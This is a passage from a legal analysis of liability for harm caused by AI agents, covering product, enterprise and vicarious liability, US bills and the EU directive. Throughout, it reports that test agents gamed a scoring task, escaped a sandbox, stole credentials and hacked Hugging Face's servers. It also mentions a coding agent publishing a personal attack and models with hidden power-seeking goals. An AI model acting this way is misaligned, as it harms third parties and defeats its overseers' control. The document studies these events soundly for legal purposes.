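Their approach would let a court treat a hacking test in a laboratory differently from a chatbot or a self-driving car, even if the same model were involved. It would also create a new dispute over how to describe the incident, because each party would want the description that led to the rule more favourable to it.

### Logue's three conditions for enterprise liability

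Some scholars would not require a defect at all. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI systems. Under this rule, known as enterprise liability, the business pays even for the accidents that reasonable care does not prevent. Logue thinks it is justified when three conditions hold:

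- The enterprise is the cheapest deterrable cost avoider. In other words, among the parties whose behaviour liability could change, it can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.
- Consumers are undeterrable. They misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers do not charge them more for using dangerous AI products, so they have no financial reason to demand safer ones.
- The remaining risk is idiosyncratic and insurable. Accidents happen more or less independently, so the enterprise can insure against them and include the cost in its prices.

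Logue would put this into a federal compensation statute modelled on workers' compensation, but he thinks courts could also use the conditions to move towards enterprise liability case by case. He would not extend enterprise liability to AI that gives financial advice. An adviser can prevent careless mistakes but not a market crash, which hurts all its clients at once and nobody can insure against.

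Loss of control easily meets the first condition, since the developer can do far more than a stranger to keep an agent contained. Whether it meets the second is less clear. A bystander does not choose the product, so better information about it would not help him, but a company like Hugging Face chooses how well to secure its own systems, and its insurer may set premiums accordingly. The third condition probably holds for scattered small accidents but not for large ones. Copies of a model share its flaws, and the agents in July acted together, so a serious escape could cause many losses at once, as a market crash does.

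Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026). He argues that strict enterprise liability could dramatically increase what potential victims pay to insure against injury, and could leave them worse off even if it made AI somewhat safer. This is a good argument about customers, who would pay for the developer's insurance through higher prices, but it is weaker for bystanders who buy nothing from the developer.

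### Product, service or speech

Product liability only applies to products. If an AI model is a service, the claimant normally has to prove negligence, and if the harm comes from the content of the model's output, the developer can argue that the First Amendment protects it. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a reference book about wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas in the book, but it suggested that product liability might apply to software that failed to work as intended.

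Software companies have seldom had to test this. Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an implicit "liability wall" around them. Most tort law concerns physical harm, lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in programming, and users agree to contracts that disclaim liability. Ball sees cracks in the wall, including a case about a Snapchat filter that showed users their speed. He says Snap was found liable, but the appeals court in *Lemmon v Snap* (2021) only decided that the federal immunity for websites did not block a claim of negligent design, which let the parents of young men who had died in a high-speed crash continue their lawsuit.

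The best-known ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a suit brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product claims to proceed insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision, and it does not bind other judges. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (Tsalidis, 2026), a paper for the Future of Life Institute, says that developers still argue that state product liability laws do not apply to them.

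A claimant would have an easier product liability case over loss of control than over a harmful conversation. An agent that steals credentials and runs code on someone else's server is not conveying ideas to anyone, so the distinction in *Garcia* would favour the claimant. The developer's better argument is that it provides a service rather than a product, because customers usually send requests to a model on the developer's machines and never receive a copy.

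### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement of product liability distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects and inadequate warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. Even a manufacturer that took all possible care is liable for such a defect.

A court would probably call a model's misalignment a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. Every copy of a model contains the same numbers, and the training process that produced them may have run exactly as planned. A claimant might still argue that a model has a manufacturing defect if it breaks its developer's written rules, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke OpenAI's. If the court agreed, the claimant would not have to show how anyone could have built a better model. But the written rules describe the result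 the developer hoped for, not a blueprint that one faulty copy failed to match.

Warnings are of little use to bystanders, because the developer cannot know in advance whom its agents will attack. They matter more to a deployer, which would want to know before running an agent on its own network that the model had looked for ways out of its sandbox in earlier tests. If the developer did not disclose this and the agent then escaped and hurt someone, the victim could argue that a warning would have led the deployer to contain the agent better.

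American courts use two main tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. The 1998 Restatement adopted a version of the risk-utility test, which Ball describes as more like negligence than strict liability.

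Claimants would prefer the consumer-expectations test, because few people expect a computer program to attack a company on its own initiative. California still uses this test, but in *Soule v General Motors* (1994) its highest court limited it to products whose safe performance people can judge from everyday experience, which is unlikely to include AI agents practising cyberattacks. The alternative test is still fairly generous to claimants. Under *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

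### A reasonable alternative to a misaligned model

In states that follow the 1998 Restatement, the claimant usually must prove that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In a case about a ladder, an engineer can draw a safer ladder. An expert in an AI case would have to propose a change to how the developer trained the model or to what it built around the model, because nobody can write out a better set of numbers for a neural network directly.

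Challenging how the model was trained is more ambitious. A plaintiff's expert might argue that OpenAI should have trained its research model to give up when a task is impossible. OpenAI would reply that agents are useful largely because they persist, and the expert would have to show that a model trained to give up was safer without being much worse at its job. Retraining a frontier model to show this could cost more than the victim had lost.

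Safeguards are easier to test. For example, the developer could have kept the model's refusals, used a monitor to stop suspicious actions, or prevented agents from leaving each other messages. An expert with access to the system could run the same tasks thousands of times with and without the safeguard and count the escapes, which nobody can do with a car crash. The result could still be challenged, because the model might detect that it was being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

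The parties would also dispute what the product is. If it is the model alone, a stronger sandbox is a precaution in using the product, not a different design. If it is the whole system, including the sandbox and the tools, the claimant can propose the same system on a network with no route to the internet, which is a much simpler alternative than an aligned model.

Product liability works best when developers already know how to make a safer product, and it offers less help with the hazards that most worry Weil. Suppose a released model acquired a hidden goal in training, and nobody yet knows how to train such a capable model without that risk. The only safer course was not to release it, and courts have rarely accepted the argument that a product should not have been sold at all. In *O'Brien v Muskin* (1983), New Jersey's highest court let a jury consider whether an above-ground swimming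 pool with a slippery vinyl bottom was too dangerous to sell even if no better design existed, but the state's legislature soon restricted the rule. The Restatement makes an exception for designs that are "manifestly unreasonable", such as an exploding cigar, but a useful AI model is unlikely to qualify.

### When the developer has sold nothing

The obstacle most specific to loss of control is that several of the 2026 incidents happened during testing. American product liability applies to companies in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products, but OpenAI was running its own agents, mostly on an unreleased model.

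Hugging Face was not using the agents, but this matters much less. In *Elmore v American Motors* (1969), a car with an alleged defect went out of control and hit another vehicle, and California's highest court allowed the people in the other vehicle to sue the manufacturer. The court reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers, who can inspect a product before they choose it. Hugging Face could use this reasoning if OpenAI had supplied the agents to someone else.

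Strict product liability does not always require a formal sale. In *Delaney v Towmotor* (1964), a manufacturer had lent a forklift to a company to try out, and a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer could be strictly liable when the forklift injured a worker. A developer that gives a model to an outside testing company might be in a similar position, which could matter in the incident that Meta blamed on Irregular. But the manufacturer in *Delaney* had handed the forklift over to another company.

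A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was selling to the public. Hugging Face could argue that the public product contained the same defect. OpenAI would answer that it had reduced the safeguards for the test, so the system that caused the harm was not the one its customers used. Hugging Face would then need evidence that the public version would have behaved the same way.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities has the opposite limitation, since it rarely applies to sellers. So someone harmed by an internal test has a better argument under that doctrine, while someone harmed by a released model has a better one under product liability. Neither doctrine does much to help a company whose loss is purely financial. For example, courts generally limit strict product liability to personal injury and damage to property other than the product.

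### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could change these rules. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025) in the US Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill defines AI systems as products and would let a claimant sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defective condition that made the product unreasonably dangerous. In the last case, the developer would be strictly liable even if it had exercised "all possible care".

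Parts of the bill fit misaligned models well. Its definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not escape liability simply because it never intended the behaviour. The same definition would make it harder to argue that such behaviour is a manufacturing defect. A claimant alleging careless design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the design was manifestly unreasonable. However, a court could infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The strict liability provision does not expressly require proof of an alternative design. Claimants would presumably prefer to sue under that provision, and developers would ask judges to read the requirement into it.

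The bill may not cover internal testing, even though its definition of "developer" includes someone who builds a system for their own use. Both the strict liability provision and the test for defective design refer to the product's condition at the time of "sale or distribution", and there is no such time if the company has neither sold nor distributed the model. The bill also treats a company that runs its own system as a deployer, but a deployer is generally liable only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, or if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. None of these conditions describes the July tests well.

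Another problem is that, on the most natural reading of the bill, Hugging Face could not bring its own claim. The provision on who may sue lists the US Attorney General, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but not companies, even though the bill's definition of a "person" includes them. The bill does count financial injury as harm, which would help a company with large cleanup costs, and one of its headings refers to harm to a "business or consumer". The omission of companies may be a drafting mistake, but a court would not necessarily correct it.

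The bill would leave room for stronger state laws. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, it would override state law only where the two conflict. The legislative tracker behind PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still placed the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Other legislators have borrowed the approach. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 has similar rules on developers, deployers and manifestly unreasonable designs (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, a bill introduced in February 2026, would create state claims for defective design, poor warnings and broken warranties. In September, Senate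 negotiators were discussing a duty to design safe AI products (Rozen, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, 2026). On 7 October, a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). Hawley has since drawn on hacking law for a narrower bill about AI agents.

### The European directive

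The European Union has settled several questions that American courts are still debating. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, expressly makes software a product. This includes software used through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The main exception is free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

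The directive is also better suited to internal testing. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that makes a product for its own use, and liability can begin when the company puts the product "into service", meaning its first commercial use in the EU if it hasn't already been marketed there. A developer testing an unreleased model in Paris could therefore be liable without selling it. A test on American servers would probably fall outside the rule, although a victim could argue that agents running code on a French server were in use in France.

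Under the European test, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's ability to keep learning, but the claimant does not have to prove an alternative design. This should make the test easier to meet when an agent does something plainly unacceptable and nobody can say how to train it better.

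Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. Legally, a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. A developer could therefore still have legal control of a model after losing control, in the ordinary sense, of an agent that runs on it.

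The strongest remaining defence is that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer might use it if a model had a hidden goal that no existing test could reveal. But the relevant knowledge includes what researchers learn after release, for as long as the developer controls the model. Published reports of earlier escapes would make the defence harder to use for similar behaviour, though a new kind of failure might still qualify. The directive also lets countries limit the defence, and Hungary has done so for pharmaceuticals, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026).

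The rules on evidence could make a large difference. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose this evidence or if the product obviously malfunctioned during ordinary use. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if proving them is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that they are likely. Developers can rebut all of these presumptions, but they would have to explain what their system did, and they are better placed than the victim to find that out.

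The directive would still not have helped Hugging Face, because only natural persons can claim. They can recover for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data, but not for purely financial losses or for damage to property or data that they use only professionally. If an escaped agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner could have a claim, but the hosting company would need another legal basis to recover the cost of rebuilding its servers.

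### Adoption in Europe and the directive that the EU abandoned

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* found that only Hungary had adopted the necessary legislation. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland added Croatia and counted 12 countries that had started and 13, including France and Spain, that had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. On 4 December, Ireland still had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), even though the government had said it would meet the deadline. At least three countries had finished by early December, but there was no sign that most of the 27 would finish in time.

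The delay matters because someone suing a private company generally cannot rely on a directive that their country has not yet put into national law. National versions will also differ somewhat, despite the EU's aim of uniform rules. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficulties of proof, according to Eversheds Sutherland. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, including suppliers and regulators, though a third party's refusal will not create a presumption against the defendant. In an AI case, a court might order disclosure from a company that had tested the model.

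The new rules cover only products that enter the market or go into service after 8 December 2026, so they do not apply to the July incident. Jones Day notes that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the rules, which could happen quickly with AI models. The United Kingdom is further behind. Legal 500 reports that the Law Commission for England and Wales proposed on 8 October to treat software and AI systems as products under the UK's strict liability regime, but does not expect to publish its final report until late 2027.

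The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have done more for businesses. It was meant to make fault easier to prove in ordinary claims over harm from AI, and companies as well as individuals could have used it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). A European company in Hugging Face's position would therefore have to rely mainly on its country's ordinary law of fault.

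## Treating the developer as an employer answerable for the AI

An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment, however carefully the employer chose, trained and supervised that employee. If a company's delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist has to prove that the driver was careless, but not that the company was. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". It is the most familiar form of vicarious liability, which is liability for someone else's tort.

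Some scholars want to treat an AI agent like an employee and hold its developer liable as the employer. The victim would have to show that the agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it, but not that an engineer was careless or that a safer design existed. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, makes the fullest case for this approach. Employers are held liable because they can select and train their staff and buy insurance, and because employees often cannot afford the damages. Lior thinks these reasons are stronger for AI, because an AI system has no money at all and a stranger can do nothing to protect herself from it. An employer who must pay for every wrong also has a reason to consider how much of the activity to carry on.

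The rule would be milder than strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, since the company would pay only if the agent fell short of what the law expects of a person. Ramakrishnan's worry about medical chatbots therefore carries less weight here. If a model made a reasonable but wrong diagnosis, its developer would owe nothing, just as a clinic owes nothing when its doctor makes a reasonable mistake.

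Kolt (2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. This casts doubt on the argument about supervision, but the argument about compensation doesn't depend on supervision, and a developer that cannot supervise its agents can still run fewer of them.

### The missing tort

An employer takes on only the employee's liability, as the highest court of the District of Columbia explained in *Convit v Wilson* (2009). Under this rule, if a delivery driver hits a cyclist but is not at fault, the delivery company owes the cyclist nothing. An AI agent owes no duties in tort, so its developer has no liability to take on.

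OpenAI already answers for its human staff. If the people who advised on 27 June that the test run could continue were careless, the company is liable. There is a gap in liability when an AI agent does something outrageous and no human was at fault.

Lior's argument doesn't fully close this gap. She compares an AI agent to a judgment-proof employee, one who cannot pay damages. But a penniless employee who breaks a window still owes the owner for it, and the employer becomes liable for that same wrong. An AI agent has no liability of its own for an employer to share. Agency law also requires both sides to agree to the relationship, and Lior accepts that the idea of an AI system consenting is problematic. She replies that the strict liability behind the analogy matters more than a perfect fit. That is a reason for a legislature to adopt the rule, but a judge who has to apply existing doctrine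 will probably want a closer fit.

A court or legislature could supply the missing tort by asking what tort a person would have committed by doing what the agent did. This is easy in the Hugging Face case, because a person who used stolen credentials to run code on a company's servers would commit trespass to chattels, an intentional interference with someone else's movable property. In *Intel v Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court limited this tort, as applied to computers, to conduct that damages the system or impairs how it works. Hugging Face could probably meet that requirement because it had to rebuild machines. It would also have less trouble with the rules on purely financial loss that complicate its other claims.

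Comparing an AI with a person is harder when a tort depends on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes two responses. A court could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could ignore intention and hold the people who design, train and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care.

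Ayres and Balkin argue that the best reason for examining a human defendant's state of mind is to protect liberty. The US Supreme Court, for example, requires proof of a culpable state of mind in prosecutions for threats, because people might otherwise be afraid to say lawful things. AI programs have no such liberty to protect. Ayres and Balkin conclude that people should not, in general, be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

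The choice between these methods matters most when the company was careful. Presuming intention would establish the wrong that respondeat superior requires, so Hugging Face could win even if OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution. Under the objective standard, at least as Ayres and Balkin apply it to defamation, liability still depends on the company's own conduct. If a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would treat the model as a defectively designed product and hold its designers liable for negligence. A claimant could already argue most of that under existing law.

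In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh a set of factors to decide whether to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They think attributing such conduct to a company serves the practical purposes of legal personhood without making the system a legal person. O'Keefe et al. (2025) would instead impose legal duties on AI agents directly.

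### The Rhode Island and New York bills

In early 2025, the Rhode Island legislators Victoria Gu and Lauren Carson proposed a bill that would write the comparison with a person into law. Gu, who chaired the state Senate's new committee on AI, said in remarks carried by the local news site What's Up Newp (2025) that the bill was about accidental harm that a system's user never intended. According to a press release from the Rhode Island General Assembly, if the user was neither malicious nor negligent, the victim probably has no claim against the user and will struggle to prove that the developer was negligent.

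The proposal consisted of S 358 in the Senate and a companion bill, H 5224, in the House. The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), would make a developer strictly liable for injuries to people who were not using its model. The model's conduct would have to amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind". The developer would not be strictly liable if the user, or a company that had modified the model, had intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it. The bill would cover models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and some versions that other companies had adapted from them.

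The bill would also solve the problem of intention by requiring courts to presume that an AI system had the relevant state of mind if a person who took similar actions in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer could rebut this presumption with evidence, but not by arguing that AI systems cannot have mental states. In the Hugging Face case the evidence would probably hurt OpenAI, since METR found that the agents had recognised the attack as unethical.

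A developer could escape strict liability by proving that its model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. This would protect the developer of a model that diagnoses patients as carefully as a doctor does, but not the developer of one that practises hacking by breaking into a stranger's servers.

On 18 March 2025, a Senate committee recommended holding S 358 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025), and BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025) lists it as dead on 20 June. By then, Assembly member Alex Bores had introduced nearly the same wording in the New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). That bill's last recorded action, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025), is a referral to the science and technology committee on 7 January 2026.

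Carson tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, which went to the House Judiciary Committee. This version, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), has no minimum size for models and protects users as well as strangers. It also changes the condition about users, which matters when a company runs its own model, as OpenAI did in July. Under the 2025 wording, OpenAI could avoid strict liability by showing that, as the model's user, it could reasonably have anticipated the attack. Few defendants would want to prove that, but the earlier escapes would make it easier to prove and so weaken Hugging Face's claim under the 2025 bill. The 2026 wording excludes only conduct that the user or an intermediary intended or caused by negligence, so OpenAI would be liable either as a careless user or as the developer.

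In other respects the new bill is worse for victims. If a user's negligence led to the harm, the developer would owe nothing under the bill, even if the user had no money. Meeting the human standard of care would become an "absolute defense", which would defeat claims under the common law and existing statutes too. A carmaker whose self-driving system had driven as carefully as a person could use this defense against a product liability claim, even if the company had ignored a cheap improvement that would have prevented the crash.

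### The two bouncers

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do. Under the Third Restatement of Agency, another of the American Law Institute's summaries, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or do something subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

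Weil illustrates the distinction with two nightclub bouncers. The club is liable if one breaks a patron's arm by working the door too roughly, but not if the other leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The club presumably wanted neither assault, but only the first bouncer was doing his job, however badly, when he hurt someone.

On this analysis, the agents that attacked Hugging Face resemble the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing the goal that OpenAI had set. OpenAI's instructions against using other routes would not necessarily protect it, because otherwise any employer could escape liability simply by forbidding misconduct. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver caused an accident by blocking a rival company's bus to get ahead of it, which his employer had forbidden in writing. The English court still held the employer liable, because the driver was driving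 the bus for its business.

Suppose a model acquired a goal in training that its developer never intended, such as getting as much computing power as possible. While doing an ordinary programming task, it hacks into a cloud company and takes over servers for its own use. Weil thinks the developer would probably escape vicarious liability for this kind of misconduct. The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result about a human employee in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). An auditor with a grudge against his employer had put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online, and the court held that the supermarket was not vicariously liable because he was pursuing a personal vendetta.

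The rule would excuse developers in the most alarming cases. It would also give them a perverse reason to argue that a model was more badly misaligned than it appeared, because they would be liable for its misconduct in the course of a task but not in pursuit of its own goals.

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, rejects the distinction. She argues that AI agents "have no frolics to engage in" because their creators have coded their purposes into them, so even a misaligned agent never leaves the scope of employment. In her earlier article, she expected them to show "excessive loyalty", taking extreme measures to finish the assigned task. That describes most of what happened in July well, but the idea of coded purposes does not fit today's models well, because developers train them on examples and rewards and may not know what goals they have learned.

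Lior's better argument is that an AI agent, unlike a human employee, has no private life. The jealous bouncer was acting as a private person when he attacked his rival, and the rival can sue him. An AI agent is at work whenever it is running, and if its developer is not liable for what it does, usually nobody else is liable either.

American courts also disagree about how much an employee's motive matters. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship opened valves and flooded the dry dock where it lay. A federal appeals court held the government liable even though he was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, reasoning that an enterprise should pay for accidents characteristic of its activities. California does not require a motive to serve the employer either. In *Lisa M. v Henry Mayo Newhall Memorial Hospital* (1995), its highest court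 nevertheless refused to hold a hospital liable for a technician's sexual assault on a patient, because the assault did not grow out of his work.

The reasoning in *Bushey* suggests a way to distinguish an AI model from the jealous bouncer. The nightclub did nothing to create the bouncer's jealousy, which is a risk of human life in general, whereas unintended goals are a risk of training AI models and result from the developer's own work. A court that followed *Bushey* could therefore hold the developer liable even though the model was not serving any purpose of the company.

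The strict liability rule that Weil prefers would also avoid this question, because the victim would not have to prove whose goal the model was pursuing. The Rhode Island and New York bills have no scope-of-employment test, so a developer would be liable for the theft of the servers as well as for the attack on Hugging Face. The bills therefore go further than respondeat superior, although they start from the same comparison with a person.

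### Drift and the record of the interaction

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, also uses the law of employees who leave their work, but puts the user in the employer's position. The approach depends on how the person and the AI system divide the planning between them:

- Pure tool use: the person controls each step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary product liability applies if the tool is defective.
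- Collaborative planning: either the person sets a goal and the AI system chooses the steps, or the AI system gives advice and the person acts on it.
- Autonomous drift: the AI system changes its own goals or starts actions without checking with the user, and ends up outside any plan the user could have endorsed.

Courts distinguish an employee's "detour", a small departure from the job, from a "frolic", a departure so large that the employer is no longer liable. Yao compares autonomous drift to a frolic. Yao's main example is a companion chatbot that gradually begins to encourage self-harm, though its user never asked for that. The user is then not responsible for what the system did, and the developer is strictly liable for a design defect because it built a system that could drift without a way to check back with the user.

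To distinguish drift from a badly chosen method, a court would examine the log of what the user and the system did, looking for a chain of stated subgoals or actions that leads from a goal a person had set to the harmful step. If there is such a chain, the agent used unauthorised means to an authorised end. If there is none, or the agent was pursuing a new goal that it had never put to the user, it drifted. The court would classify each harmful step separately. Yao applies this test to a February 2026 report about a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Its operator had authorised it to find bugs and to blog. The operator and the agent were therefore planning together at first, but the agent began to drift when it wrote the attack.

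The Hugging Face attack was mostly not drift by this standard, since a fairly clear chain leads from passing the test to studying the scorer to breaking into the company that held useful files. A model with a hidden goal would be harder to classify, because it might state subgoals that looked like part of the task. The developer or deployer also usually controls the log. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company that kept poor records, or make it prove its case. This would address missing logs but not misleading ones.

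This approach answers the worry about the jealous bouncer only if product liability is available. When the developer has sold the model, responsibility passes from the user to the developer, but in an internal test the same company is both user and developer. OpenAI could then avoid liability to the victim of a drifting research model as an employer, because the model was on a frolic, and as a manufacturer, because it had not supplied the model to anyone.

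### Who the employer is

A released model usually takes directions from several parties. The developer trains it and sets general rules, a deployer adds instructions and tools, and a user gives it a task. Respondeat superior requires the victim to identify an employer among them.

Lior considers two tests for identifying the employer. Under the first, taken from Israeli agency law, the employer is whoever sent the agent on the mission. She prefers the American approach, under which the employer is the party best able to monitor, supervise and guide the agent. When a security robot patrolling a shopping centre runs over a child, the centre would be the employer if it had sent the robot on patrol and could watch it. The designer would share the liability if it knew about the malfunction and had failed to update the software. Employers who share control would be jointly and severally liable,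 so the victim could collect the whole sum from any of them and leave them to divide it.

In Yao's view, a user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent is usually more like someone who hires an independent contractor than like an employer. People are generally not liable for their contractors' torts, and Yao argues that liability should instead fall on the developer or deployer that gave the agent dangerous abilities without suitable limits. This is fair to a customer who asks for a cheap flight and doesn't know how the agent will find one. But courts make exceptions to the contractor rule for especially dangerous work, and a company that told an agent to practise hacking would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the danger.

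Developers object that they cannot control what their customers do. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025) opposed the first Rhode Island bill, arguing that the original developer of a model can see little or nothing of how a deployer uses it, and that many products combine several models from different teams. The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) made the same objection to H 8052. The objection is reasonable for models that anyone can download and modify, but weaker when customers send their requests to the developer's own machines, where the developer can monitor the model, change it or switch it off.

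Lior expects control to pass from developers to operators as AI agents become common, but the law on borrowed workers suggests that this shift may be slower when developers host the models. In *Standard Oil v Anderson* (1909), a winch operator employed by Standard Oil injured a man who was loading a ship for another company. The operator took his signals from that company's crew, but the US Supreme Court held that he was still doing Standard Oil's work under its control. A user's prompts to a hosted model are a little like those signals, because they determine when the model acts and what it is asked to do, while the developer keeps control of the model itself.

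Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for the less visible parties behind an AI agent, and proposes adapting it rather than abandoning it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* to stop trying to separate human contributions from the machine's where that is impossible, and to use strict or no-fault compensation schemes at the enterprise level.

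The incident that Meta blamed on Irregular, its outside testing company, would be a difficult test for all these approaches. Under Lior's approach, both companies could be employers, and the victim could collect the full amount from either without first working out which had been in charge.

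## Contracts made by AI agents and contracts that shift the loss

Agency law also decides who must honour a contract made through somebody else, a question that now arises when an AI agent buys something. One shopping agent paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. An agent that had escaped its operator's control could spend far more, for example by renting thousands of servers on the operator's account. Companies also use contracts to decide in advance which of them will bear a loss, and some people would allocate most AI risk this way.

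### Authority without a legal agent

A contract that a legal agent makes binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. Actual authority covers what the principal asked for and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the job to require. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent given up to $100 to send a document by overnight mail. He can choose the carrier, but if he spends $150 he may have to cover the extra $50. Apparent authority depends on what the principal has led other people to believe. If a company gives someone the title of vice-president and a stack of purchase orders, a seller can usually hold the company to a large order he places, even if the company had privately forbidden him to place one.

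An AI agent cannot pay the extra $50, and the seller cannot sue it for claiming authority it lacked, as he could sue a human agent. The loss therefore falls on the user or the seller. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, the user will usually bear it, because giving an agent his account and card details gives the seller good reason to believe that the orders come from the user.

Riedl and Desai compare agency law with the way computer scientists think about agents. Computer scientists mostly ask whether a system does what its user or programmer wants, which corresponds roughly to actual authority. Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have neglected loyalty and disclosure to third parties.

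A legal agent must act only for the principal's benefit. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to buy something for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450 but buys the $450 one because the platform that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, even though the user got what he asked for within his budget and may never learn of the cheaper offer. The rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 make such conflicts possible because they rank the platform's and the developer's instructions above the user's.

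A legal agent who hides that he is acting for someone else becomes liable on the contract himself, so he has a good reason to disclose it. An AI agent that reserves restaurant tables doesn't face this liability. If it doesn't disclose whom it is acting for and nobody turns up, the restaurant may have no one to charge.

Riedl and Desai expect existing payment systems to catch many mistakes, because sellers check that a buyer can pay and card issuers can often reverse a purchase. This is probably right for an everyday purchase such as eggs. They also argue, less convincingly, that alignment training makes an agent with an innocent task increasingly unlikely to adopt a plan that overtly harms anyone. The Hugging Face attack the following year is evidence against this, although OpenAI had weakened its models' refusals for that test.

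### The agent as a tool

American statutes on electronic contracts mostly do not address authority. Forty-nine states have adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' model law, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the Act applies only when both parties have agreed to deal electronically. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to records "without review or action by an individual". Two such programs can make a contract even if no human knew about it. The official commentary explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, and that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results.

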